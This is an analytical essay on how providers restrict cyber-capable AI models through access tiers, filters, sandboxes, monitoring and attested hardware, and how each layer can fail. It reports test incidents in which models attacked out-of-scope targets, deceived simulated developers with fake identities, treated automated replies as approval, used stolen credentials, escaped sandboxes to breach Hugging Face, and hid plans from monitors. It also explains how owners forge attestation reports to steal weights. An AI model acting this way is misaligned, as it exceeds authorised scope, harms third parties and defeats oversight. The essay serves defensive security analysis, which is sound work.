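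The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reports that training for GPT-6 Cyber included a simulation modelled on the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents left their test environment. The model may therefore have learned to avoid that kind of breach without learning to respect scope in general. OpenAI's own *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

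AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra gave a much worse result. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes simulations in which models could carry out a supply chain attack, which plants harmful code in software that others rely on. With its cyber classifiers off, Astra completed such an attack on targets outside the scope in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra deceived simulated developers with false identities and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope.

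AISI's 29.2 percent and OpenAI's 0.07 percent can't be compared directly. AISI tested Astra, while OpenAI tested GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra with further training, some of it on staying within scope. AISI counted completed attacks and OpenAI counted out-of-scope actions. That would tend to make AISI's figure lower, so the gap must come from the models, the situations or the instructions. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, AISI had also given Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts. This may have pushed the model towards other routes.

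How the same two models compare depends on the situation. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. In AISI's simulation, Astra did much worse than Sol. Astra was also flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials in OpenAI's simulation, and in one case it extracted a service's credential and used it to read Slack messages. An agent with a properly limited account can widen its own access if it finds someone else's password.

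Both AISI's test and OpenAI's honeypot are also weakened by the possibility that a model may recognise a test. If GPT-6 Cyber recognised the honeypot as a decoy, it might have behaved better than it would in real use. In AISI's simulation, Astra might have held back because it suspected that someone was watching, or attacked more freely because it thought the targets were not real. It sometimes justified its actions by claiming that the attack wasn't dangerous or wasn't forbidden. AISI names awareness of the test as the main limitation of its results, but thinks the model might attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

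Reading a model's written reasoning can reveal whether it suspects a test, but this method is becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra controls its reasoning text better than Sol does and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded.

Vague instructions can also lead to violations. In July, AISI gave GPT-5.6 Sol live internet access so that it could download tools for an attack on a simulated network. AISI meant to authorise attacks only inside that network. The prompt listed several off-limits systems but didn't explain how the agents were allowed to use the internet. According to OpenAI, Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way in, and AISI thinks the omission may have contributed. The hospital tester's instructions should therefore cover the outside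 services the agent may use on the way, as well as the permitted servers.

Asking for permission should help when an agent's instructions don't cover a situation. In the September test, Astra often asked before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A firm that runs agents overnight with automatic replies could create the same problem. GPT-6 Cyber checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour. These checks can catch an obvious violation, but only the hospital can confirm whether it agreed to a particular test.

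## Can the software around the model be bypassed?

It helps little that a tester is genuine and their agent respects its scope if other people's requests can reach the model without passing the access check. Anderson required a reference monitor to check every access, resist tampering and be small enough for people to analyse. An AI service consists of many programs, and only some of them can be that small.

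### One request from sign-in to log

Suppose the hospital's penetration tester works for a firm in a high cyber tier and asks for an exploit for the patient-records server. The right-hand column gives general examples of how the software around a model can fail, not known faults in any company's service.

| Step | What the software does | How a request could miss the check |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Confirms that the request comes from the firm's account | An old test account still works without the usual sign-in |
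| Tier lookup | Reads which capabilities the firm may use | A server keeps an outdated copy of the record after the provider withdraws the tier |
| Filter | Judges the request and the answer | Another product reaches the same model by a route with no filter |
| Model | Writes the answer | Somebody runs a copy of the weights elsewhere |
| Tools | Run commands for an agent | The agent finds a connection that the tool controls don't cover |
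| Log | Keeps a record for later review | One sales channel keeps no record, or nobody reads it |

When a filter is overloaded, the operator must either make customers wait or send their requests on unchecked. The principle of fail-safe defaults requires making them wait. The software must also stop sending text as soon as the filter flags it. In tests of Anthropic's early weapons filter, the one apparent success in getting past it occurred because the software kept sending text after the classifier had flagged it.

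Under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, access is off by default on most products. After Anthropic's approval, an administrator still has to assign access to a workspace or role. In Claude Enterprise, the built-in roles never include it, so the administrator has to create or edit a custom role. If the administrator forgets, the tester will complain, but nobody complains when an engineer forgets to connect the filter to a new product, so the provider has to search for such gaps itself.

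### What people can verify

The tier lookup is a small program with few enough possible cases that engineers can compare every one with the written policy. Suppose a service has four levels of access (including none) and 20 restricted capabilities, and that an account can be active or suspended, with data retention on or off. That makes 4 × 20 × 2 × 2 = 320 cases. Sign-in and key release have too many possible inputs to check this way, but their rules are exact, so engineers can state a rule such as the key broker's mathematically and try to prove that the program follows it.

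Nobody can prove that the filter always makes the right decision. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts, too many to check one by one. Even unlimited computing power wouldn't be enough, because a proof needs an exact definition of the right answer, and nobody has one for "this request would help an attacker". The filter is a large neural network because that judgement is too complicated to write down as rules.

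seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) produced a machine-checked proof that seL4's code always follows its specification, to their knowledge the first such proof for a complete general-purpose kernel. Unlike testing, a proof can rule out bugs, provided the specification is right and the assumptions hold.

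In 2009 those assumptions included a correct compiler. For some processors, the proof now reaches the binary code the machine runs, so users no longer have to trust the compiler, which was one of Anderson's worries in 1972. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions. Users still have to trust about 340 lines of low-level assembly code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines that start the system. They also have to trust that the hardware works as the model predicts and that nobody has tampered with it. The proof that secrets don't leak doesn't cover timing channels, through which a program can learn something from how long an operation takes.

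The proof also assumes that devices with direct access to memory are absent or behave properly. A GPU normally has such access, so engineers would also have to verify its large driver before the proof could apply to an AI server. Servers also use processors with many cores, and Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes the proof for a multi-core version as work in progress. A provider could avoid both problems by running the tier lookup and key release on a small separate machine.

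A provider can still gain a lot by replacing judgements with rules that ordinary software can enforce, such as "this account may not call GPT-6 Cyber" or "this server may not have the key to the cybersecurity module". Part of an agent's authorised scope can also be enforced this way, as a list of network addresses. Ordinary software can't enforce "only for defensive purposes", so the filter has to handle that rule. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, makes a similar distinction in TechTarget's *What CISOs should take from the Hugging Face-OpenAI incident*, where he compares guardrails to etiquette and access control to law.

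### Leaving the software behind

A thief who has the weights can run the model without any of these programs. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* raises the possibility that an employee could use a well-behaved AI to pass the weights to a foreign government. It also describes the "helpful-only" models that evaluators use, which lack the guardrails of the public versions. A thief who stole one would not have to find a way to stop it from refusing requests.

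Because the weights are so large, the provider has a simple defence against theft: limiting how fast the servers that hold them can send data out. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. At one megabyte per second, sending out a full copy takes more than 11 days, which gives the security team time to notice. The limit is also easy to test, but it doesn't stop an administrator who can change it or remove a disk.

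An attacker can also copy some of a model's ability without its weights, by training another model on its output. This is called distillation. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that the new model can gain cyber skills without the original's safeguards, perhaps even from harmless coding answers. The original model's hidden reasoning is especially useful for distillation. In OpenAI's tests, automated attackers recovered reasoning from an earlier prompt 54 percent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and its original safeguards, and 0.2 percent of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. This improvement protects only the reasoning, so a dishonest customer can still train a model on the answers.

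Fine-tuning is a more direct route, because a customer who can train a model further may be able to train away its refusals. The provider then has to either inspect the training examples and test the resulting model, or rely on the outer filter. This would matter for a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, because its learned refusals did more than its filters to stop it from helping with advanced attacks.

A company's own staff often use models before release, when much of the customer-facing software isn't yet in place. Developers face few legal requirements for this internal use. According to Transformer, California's SB 53 makes large developers describe how they manage the risks of internal use but sets no minimum standard. It was the only one of three state laws on the subject in force at the time of Transformer's report. From January 2028, Illinois will require outside auditors to check whether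 developers follow their own safety plans, but won't require them to judge whether the plans are any good.

### A channel that Anthropic held back

Customers can buy access to Claude from Anthropic or through a cloud company, and each channel needs the same checks. Amazon Bedrock, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses to sell models from several developers, is an example of what happens when a channel lacks one of these checks.

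AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) announced in April that the model was available on Bedrock only to an initial list of approved organisations. In July, Anthropic did not offer its Cyber Verification Program on Bedrock. The October version of the programme allows all three tiers there, but only for organisations with an exemption from Anthropic's data retention rule, because Bedrock doesn't yet support the human review of automated safety flags that the programme requires by default.

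The missing review comes from a feature that customers wanted. Securosis' *aws destroyed the value proposition for bedrock* argues that companies chose Bedrock because it separated them from the model's developer, which could not use their data for its own purposes. That separation also makes it harder for the developer to investigate misuse.

Keeping the channel closed follows Anderson's requirement that the monitor always run. The filters would still have worked on Bedrock, but in the Red Team tier they blocked none of Anthropic's benchmark attacks, so review after the fact matters more there. The exemption weakens the rule because exempt organisations can use the programme with no retained data. Anthropic presumably relies on their identity and reputation instead.

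On 23 November, Anthropic opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards that includes Bedrock. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) explains that AWS runs the safeguards on Bedrock and the data stay within AWS's environment. The system is meant to catch attacks like one Anthropic reported in September. In that operation against roughly 50 organisations, an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

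The beta also answers an objection to the September announcement, which mentioned alerts only to the customer. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic now gets an alert too, though it can't see the related conversations. A firm that sells exploits can therefore no longer count on being the only one to know about a flag. Customers still only have to keep 30 days of traffic, so an attacker who spreads requests over several months may be harder to spot.

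In early December, Anthropic was still telling most Bedrock customers in its guide to wait for the new system. Once that system is available, AWS will become part of the programme's trusted computing base, because Anthropic will depend on AWS to run its monitoring correctly.

### When the model is the attacker

An AI agent can also look for a way around the software, and it can keep trying for longer than most people would. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both without guardrails. According to Transformer, the models got out of their isolated environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face that held answers to the test.

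OpenAI had removed the guardrails to measure what the models could do, so containment depended heavily on isolation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company had focused its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which models used tools.

Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had breached three companies during tests (also mentioned in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*). Meta reported similar incidents. Eduard Kovacs of SecurityWeek writes that the Anthropic and Meta cases were all connected to testing by one security firm, Irregular.

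Some experts reject the conclusion that isolation has failed as an idea. Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance told TechTarget that he saw "a sandbox with a hole" and an apparently unmonitored system. He is right that the models got through a particular flaw, but a company can't know that its next sandbox has none, so it shouldn't rely on a single sandbox to contain a model that is good at finding flaws. No customer got past an access tier in these incidents. They are still relevant to tiers because customers use the same kind of agent, which could reach the software that limits it.

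Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. Over the following weeks, it began to strengthen the isolation of these runs. It designed its network controls so that breaking into one program or supporting service would not by itself open a path to the internet, and it removed potentially vulnerable shared services. It also invested in having its models continuously attack these boundaries in simulations. New detectors read the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical boundary and staff can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

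This monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing as the activity it monitors, while Anthropic's newest filter for weapons questions probably adds less than 1 percent. A provider that monitored all its customers' agents this closely would have to charge for it or accept lower profits.

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described four layers: training models to behave as intended, sandboxes, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. OpenAI concluded from the July incident that it could not rely on sandboxes alone. ITHome's Chinese-language report adds that OpenAI no longer connects its frontier training environments to the live internet and has built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control is part of the system that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team building its own off switch,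 which is close to what Anderson wanted from a monitor.

OpenAI then replayed the records of the July incident through the new monitoring. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI built the system after studying that incident, so it was likely to pass this test.

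In September, two months after the first incident, the network boundary failed again. A model in training used a configuration mistake to reach the internet, but this time monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

### Layers that fail together

The usual argument for layers is that their miss rates multiply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this holds only if the layers fail independently. Four independent layers that each miss one attack in ten would together miss one in 10,000. Now suppose that a shared fault disables all four with probability *c*:

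chance that all four miss = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*₁ × *m*₂ × *m*₃ × *m*₄

Here each *m* is the miss rate of one layer when the shared fault is absent. If *c* is 1 percent, the combined miss rate rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 100. A fifth layer with the same fault would hardly lower that rate. Past a certain point, the provider should look for shared faults instead of adding layers.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this for software that approves or blocks an agent's actions. One layer was a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in the text of a proposed action. The others were four language models acting as judges. The test included 560 actions that should have been blocked.

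| Pair of layers | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

These figures count an action as caught if a layer refers it to a person. The second AI judge cut the misses in half, when an independent one would have cut them by about nine tenths. Yang converts such results into a number of independent layers:

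equivalent layers = log(share that both missed) ÷ log(average miss rate of one layer)

The average is a geometric mean. On this measure, the two judges together count as about 1.3 layers, while the rules and one judge together count as about 2. It isn't clear why the two judges overlap, since some actions may be hard for any judge.

Improving one layer on its own may not help either. Extra rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's own misses by 20 percent but caught nothing that had got past any group of three judges. The experiment also ran into a problem with one judge: in 50 of 112 batches, the provider supplied a different version of the model from the one Yang had requested. A company could make the same mistake with a filter, testing one version and running another.

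Yang's attackers did not adapt to the defences. Someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, and the rules missed 52.9 percent of one set of cases outside the subject they were written for. The near-perfect result for the mixed pair shows that different kinds of check fail on different ordinary cases, but it would be rash to expect the pair to do as well against a determined attacker.

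Other research finds that AI models share blind spots. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a preprint in which combining programs from five models by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the models' errors were independent. The paper also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. This is a problem for OpenAI's plan, because the company expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models.

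Some shared faults arise outside the neural networks. The tier lookup, the filter settings and the key broker may all rely on the same customer record, so one mistaken approval gets a customer past all three. One administrator's account may be able to change both the filter and the log. If several developers use the same testing firm, its mistakes can affect all of them.

A deceptive model could also weaken two of OpenAI's layers at once. If training fails to make it behave as intended, it may also hide its plans from monitors that read its reasoning, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes did when testers told it to. Detectors that read internal activity are a useful second check because they don't depend on what the model writes, and a network rule that blocks every unapproved address doesn't rely on the model's honesty at all.

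Nobody has measured *c* for a real AI service, and a company's own tests may miss the faults that its layers share. OpenAI admits in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it is difficult to argue for a model's safety as rigorously as aviation and nuclear power require. It has since agreed to let four outside organisations examine its models and safeguards, with access to source code where they need it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Their first assignments cover the models' behaviour and training, and how well OpenAI monitors the models. ITPro mentions no assignment to review the sign-in, tier lookup or key-release software, which outsiders could check much more completely than a model.

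## Can the hardware withstand the people who control it?

Even if outside reviewers found no fault in the key-release software, it would still send a restricted model to any machine that produced a convincing report from its chip. With a trusted execution environment (TEE), a developer doesn't have to trust most of the software on a machine, but still has to trust the chip, its manufacturer and anyone who can enter the server room.

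*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's TEE for virtual machines, lists what users must trust AMD to do: put no backdoor in the silicon, keep its root keys safe, write firmware without exploitable flaws, and supply authentic certificates. Using SEV-SNP to enforce an access tier also requires assumptions about the verifier that checks the attestation report and about the machine's location.

| Assumption | What happens if it is false |
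|---|---|
| The chip isolates the protected memory | The operator can read the weights and prompts, or alter the filter while it runs |
| The chip's signing key stays secret | Anyone with the key can forge a report for any software |
| The firmware is current | The operator can use a flaw that the maker has already fixed |
| The verifier can recognise and refuse old versions | The operator can reinstall faulty firmware and pass it off as the new version |
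| The maker and its suppliers are honest | The machine may contain a hidden way in before anyone switches it on |
| The verifier checks the right measurement | The report is genuine but doesn't cover the part that does the damage |
| Somebody trustworthy guards the machine | The operator can attack the chip and memory directly |

The assumption about measurements is already a problem for models that run across many GPUs. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) examined NVIDIA's B300 system, which lets customers use groups of up to eight GPUs with shared connections. A customer can verify the main processor and confirm that the GPUs are in their protected mode. But the hardware reports don't yet cover the program that manages the connections, its settings or the routes that data takes between GPUs.

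### Three places to keep the machine

When the model's developer owns the servers, attested hardware mainly protects customers' prompts from the developer and the weights from individual employees. To attack the chip, an employee would have to get equipment into a guarded room and use it without colleagues noticing. Even if he succeeded, the developer's ordinary filters and sign-in checks would still limit customers. *OpenPcc* warns that when the developer also vouches for its own chips, as Apple does, outsiders can't verify that the company has dealt with a hardware flaw or a dishonest insider.

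A cloud company also has guards and cameras, and it would lose business if customers learned that it had opened the machines they were using. But its administrators may not need to open a machine to attack it, because they control the software and start-up firmware beneath a customer's virtual machine. The flaws that matter most are therefore those an attacker can exploit without physical access.

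A customer that runs the restricted model in its own building, like the penetration testing firm, is the hardest to restrain. The firm owns the server, can install any firmware on it and can work on it in private for as long as it likes. It can also buy a second server of the same type to practise on. The developer would be relying on the firm to protect the server from the firm's own tampering.

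### What the makers promise

Neither Intel nor AMD claims that its processors can resist an owner with tools. According to *Proof of Cloud* (2025), memory encryption protects against passive physical attacks, such as removing the memory and analysing it later. Active attacks on a running machine are outside both makers' threat models, the published lists of attacks a product should withstand. Intel cites a 2021 paper to show that it stated this limit long before the recent attacks. Intel also tells anyone who relies on its attestation to find out how well the platform is physically protected.

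*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al.) points out that many people use the hardware in ways that these threat models exclude. Some blockchain services want to avoid trusting operators, so they let anyone join with a machine anywhere in the world if it passes attestation. A developer who sends encrypted weights to a customer's building similarly relies on hardware that someone else physically controls. Newer designs have the same exclusion. *PAL\*M* (2026), a system for attesting facts about AI models, assumes that NVIDIA's H100 is trustworthy and excludes physical attacks, including swapping one GPU for another.

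### Attacks published in 2025 and 2026

Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, published in the autumn of 2025, showed that the excluded attacks cost little. Researchers disclosed more flaws in 2026, and some can be exploited without physical access. In the table, SGX is Intel's TEE for single programs, while TDX and SEV-SNP are Intel's and AMD's TEEs for whole virtual machines. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory.

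| Attack | Products affected | Access and cost | Assumption broken | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Physical access; under €50 | Memory is isolated | Both: out of scope. Intel adds that a feature of newer chips helps |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Physical access or a compromised supplier; under $1,000 | The signing key is secret | Intel: out of scope |
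| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Physical access and control of the operating system; under $1,000 | Memory is isolated and, on Intel, the signing key is secret | Both: out of scope |
| Fabricked (2026) | SEV-SNP on some AMD Zen 5 products | Control of the start-up firmware; no special equipment | Memory is isolated | AMD: fixes released or planned |
| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse (2026) | SEV-SNP on AMD EPYC Milan | Control of the host's software and firmware; no special equipment | Old versions are refused and the signing key is secret | AMD: fixed the first step in 2021 and sees no need to act on the second |
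| Flaw in AMD's security processor (2026) | SEV-SNP on several EPYC generations | Physical access; no published cost | The firmware has no exploitable flaws | AMD: out of scope, but fixed anyway |

Earlier research estimated that equipment for observing a server's memory cost around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues did it for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts, and say computer hobbyists could do the same. The Battering RAM device costs even less, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university that led the work. These prices exclude the researchers' considerable time and skill, but the cost of the parts would not deter a firm that wanted to steal a restricted cyber model.

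Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that TEE.fail also requires the attacker to compromise the operating system's kernel. That is an obstacle for an intruder in a data centre, but not for the server's owner, who already controls the kernel.

The three attacks from 2025 all work because the server chips encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way every time, which creates patterns that reveal information. The chips do this so that they can protect up to a terabyte of memory. Intel's older chips for personal computers varied the encryption with each write, but they could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the server chips' encryption method with a microcode update, which alters the processor's lowest-level instructions. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) concludes that waiting for a robust fix in new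 hardware is unrealistic for now, partly because the older method was slow.

Some of Intel's newer processors can also check whether anyone has tampered with memory. This gives extra protection against Battering RAM but not against TEE.fail, which only has to observe memory. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the same processor generations as affected. AMD takes a similar position on physical attacks. Its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail, and its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* says the same about the class of attacks that includes Battering RAM.

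The hardware makers are consistent, and the operator of a well-guarded data centre may reasonably accept their terms. But those terms don't cover a developer who wants to restrict what a customer can do with hardware in the customer's own building.

A maker can still do more than its threat model requires. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a flaw that might let someone with physical access run code on the security processor, the small separate processor that signs reports. AMD began releasing fixes in November 2025 as an extra precaution. On the EPYC 7003 series, the fix doesn't change the boot loader's version number, so a verifier that looks only at that number can't tell whether a machine has the fix. AMD lists a separate status bit for checking this.

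### When the operator never opens the case

Attacks that need no physical access are more worrying for cloud companies, because chipmakers do promise protection from a dishonest administrator. Fabricked, one such attack, defeated that protection. Tom's Hardware reports that a malicious cloud host could use it to read protected memory and forge attestation reports, and that AMD's threat model treats the firmware involved as untrusted. AMD accepted the flaw as a vulnerability, and its *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* announces fixes for the affected products.

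Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, found a more lasting problem in EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. Each chip contains a secret seed from which it derives its signing keys. To stop old firmware from posing as new firmware, AMD made the key depend on the version number, which runs from 0 to 255. In simplified form,

secret for version *v* = the seed after 255 − *v* rounds of hashing

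A hash is easy to calculate and practically impossible to reverse. Firmware at version 10 receives the result of 245 rounds of hashing. To pose as version 20, it would need the result of 235 rounds, so it would have to undo ten hashes. An attacker who takes over old firmware should therefore get only the keys for that version and earlier ones, and a verifier that requires a newer version should reject the attacker's reports.

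Shen and Qin extracted the seed itself, using only software. Someone with the seed can calculate the key for every firmware version, and so can make a compromised chip appear to run the latest one. Installing the update doesn't help if the operator can reinstall the old version, extract the seed and sign reports as if the machine were up to date.

AMD replied in *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* that the attack depends on a flaw it fixed in 2021 and doesn't work on modern firmware. This reply is inadequate because operators can reinstall old firmware, which is the situation AMD designed the versioned keys to handle. Shen and Qin propose hardware changes that would protect the seed in future chips. In the meantime, a cautious developer could refuse to send weights to any Milan server, whatever firmware version it reports. The experiments don't show that later generations have the same weakness.

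Updates do sometimes fix vulnerabilities. When researchers found that an administrator could load malicious microcode on AMD processors, AMD released a fix that customers can check for in the attestation report. The fix helps only if verifiers require current firmware. Li and colleagues didn't require it because their cloud platform was out of date.

An operator may also learn something without reading protected memory, through a side channel, which is an indirect source of information such as how long a calculation takes or which parts of memory it uses. AMD's *TDXRay* discusses a research tool that traces these memory accesses on Intel TDX from the host's software, without opening the machine. AMD regards such techniques as known and outside the threat model for its own products, and advises programmers to write code whose timing doesn't depend on secrets.

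That advice suits a short encryption routine better than a whole AI service, where the words in a prompt may affect which entries the software looks up. Side channels are therefore probably a greater danger to customers' prompts than to access tiers, although a tier would fail if a side channel revealed the key to the weights.

### What a stolen signing key can do

An attacker who reads one machine's memory gets whatever that machine holds. A stolen signing key does more harm because it lets unprotected machines pass as protected ones. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the TEE.fail researchers, who said they could read a customer's data and return false output "while still faking a successfully completed attestation process".

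Suppose the penetration testing firm has extracted the signing key from one of its own processors. When the developer's key broker requests a report, the firm writes one with the broker's random number and the hash of the approved software, then signs it with the extracted key. The signature, number and hash are correct, and the firm's tier credential is genuine, so the broker releases the key that decrypts the weights. The firm then decrypts them on an ordinary server with no filter.

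Every remote check that relies on the stolen key fails in the same way. A dishonest provider could convince customers that it can't read their prompts, and an agent's developer could fake proof that a guardrail ran. Better cryptography in the broker would not help, since the broker has checked everything correctly. The Hacker News reports that the WireTap attack extracted a key even from a server in "fully trusted" status, and Chuang and colleagues did the same with TDX.

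Chuang and colleagues then tested forged reports against real applications. BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum blockchain's infrastructure, handles millions of dollars a month and relies on TDX to restrain its operators. The researchers showed that a dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and trade ahead of users without detection. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU work with no protection, because the check accepted a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer. This did not require breaking the GPU. The only evidence that the GPU was in the right machine was the processor's report, which they had forged.

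Another of their targets, the blockchain system Secret, kept one master key on every participating machine, so a single compromised machine exposed the whole network. A developer that sends a restricted model to many customers has a similar problem. Encrypting each customer's copy with a different key doesn't solve it, because every copy decrypts to the same weights. If 50 customers each had a 1 percent chance of extracting the weights in a given year, the developer would have about a 40 percent chance of losing them that year. The developer could reduce the damage by sending each server only the parts its tier needs, as GRAM's separate modules would allow.

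### Which remedies exist

| Remedy | Status | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded data centres | Exist | A remote verifier can't see the guards |
| Proof of which organisation manages a machine | AMD and Intel each have a version; one for several makers' chips is a prototype | Relies on that organisation's honesty and physical security |
| Shared registry of processors and their locations | Exists, mainly for blockchain services | Registering a machine takes a lot of work |
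| Revocation of compromised keys | Exists | Works only after someone learns of the theft |
| Tamper-evident enclosures | Exist for small devices that store keys; mainly a proposal for whole AI servers | Servers need cooling and repairs |
| Several independent roots of trust | Exist in part, since processors and GPUs have separate makers | One forged report can undermine the other |
| Memory encryption that varies with each write | Existed in older chips for personal computers | Needs new server chips |

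Guards help only if the developer knows they are guarding the machine, and ordinary attestation doesn't show where a machine is. AMD lets registered cloud companies sign attestation reports with a special key that shows the machine is theirs. Shen and Qin note that this key reaches the machine through a channel protected by the chip's own key, so it can't be more secure than the chip. Intel's equivalent, Platform Ownership Endorsements, is open to any owner but covers only Intel's TEEs.

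Sakurai's TEE Anchor would work across Intel, AMD and Arm processors. The organisation that manages a machine signs a certificate containing the processor's unique identifier. A verifier checks the ordinary report, then compares its identifier with the one in the certificate. This also catches some forged reports, because the chipmaker's certificate ties each signing key to one chip. If an attacker extracts a key from a processor at home, reports signed with it carry that processor's identifier, which the cloud company hasn't certified. In Sakurai's tests on Intel's TEEs, the extra check took only about five milliseconds.

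A certificate showing who manages a server doesn't help when the server is in the customer's own building. The penetration testing firm could truthfully certify that it manages its server, and the developer would learn only that the machine belongs to the party it wants to restrain. Sakurai's threat model also excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's machines. For a restricted model, the certificate has to come from someone other than the customer.

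A reasonable compromise is to put the customer's server in a guarded data centre run by a third company. This could suit customers who need to keep data within one country, but not a firm whose clients forbid any data to leave its building. The data centre would have to inspect new equipment, because a supplier could install WireTap's device before delivery, as The Hacker News notes. An attacker might also extract a processor's key and then sell the processor to the data centre. Sakurai suggests resetting a machine's identity information when it arrives, where the hardware allows it, and lists owner-resettable identifiers as future work.

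Other proposals are meant to establish location more directly. *Proof of Cloud* links the TEE's report to a second security chip that the cloud company has certified. According to Sakurai, this adds roughly 300 to 550 milliseconds for each report from that chip or its software equivalent, and introduces another component's weaknesses. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a public registry that matches processors to locations. Its members may visit a machine in person or attach a tamper-evident radio tag, and a majority must approve each entry. This process is slow, but it suits participants who don't trust one another.

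*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes recognising a particular GPU by small differences in its timing and combining this with evidence of its place on the network. The method works without help from the GPU's maker. But even strong evidence of a network location gives little information about who can open the machine.

Revocation is useful once a theft is known. A maker can withdraw its approval of a compromised chip, but somebody has to report the theft first, and the maker may take time to respond. An organisation with its own certificates can act sooner, and checking its revocation list added less than a millisecond in Sakurai's tests. Neither method detects an unreported theft. A firm that has extracted a key has no reason to tell anyone, and its forged reports look like those of an honest customer. The firm may already have the weights by the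 time the developer revokes the key, and revocation does not recover them.

Tamper-evident enclosures are meant to reveal the theft earlier. Banks already keep keys in small devices that erase their secrets when someone opens them. A similar case around an AI server could make the server wipe its keys as soon as someone opened it, which would be better than a seal that an inspector finds broken a month later. The case would also have to let heat out and let technicians replace faulty parts without shutting down the customer's service. It would make an attack harder, but an attacker could study it at leisure in the customer's building, and nobody can say how much harder without testing the particular design.

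Requiring signatures from several makers can make one stolen key insufficient, but, as with layers of software, only if the failures are independent. Intel and AMD both encrypt server memory deterministically, so the same type of equipment worked against both. NVIDIA's separate signature didn't protect the applications that Chuang and colleagues tested, because nothing reliably tied the GPU to the processor beside it. A GPU's report would add more protection if it also identified the processor it was connected to, in a form that the processor's owner couldn't forge.
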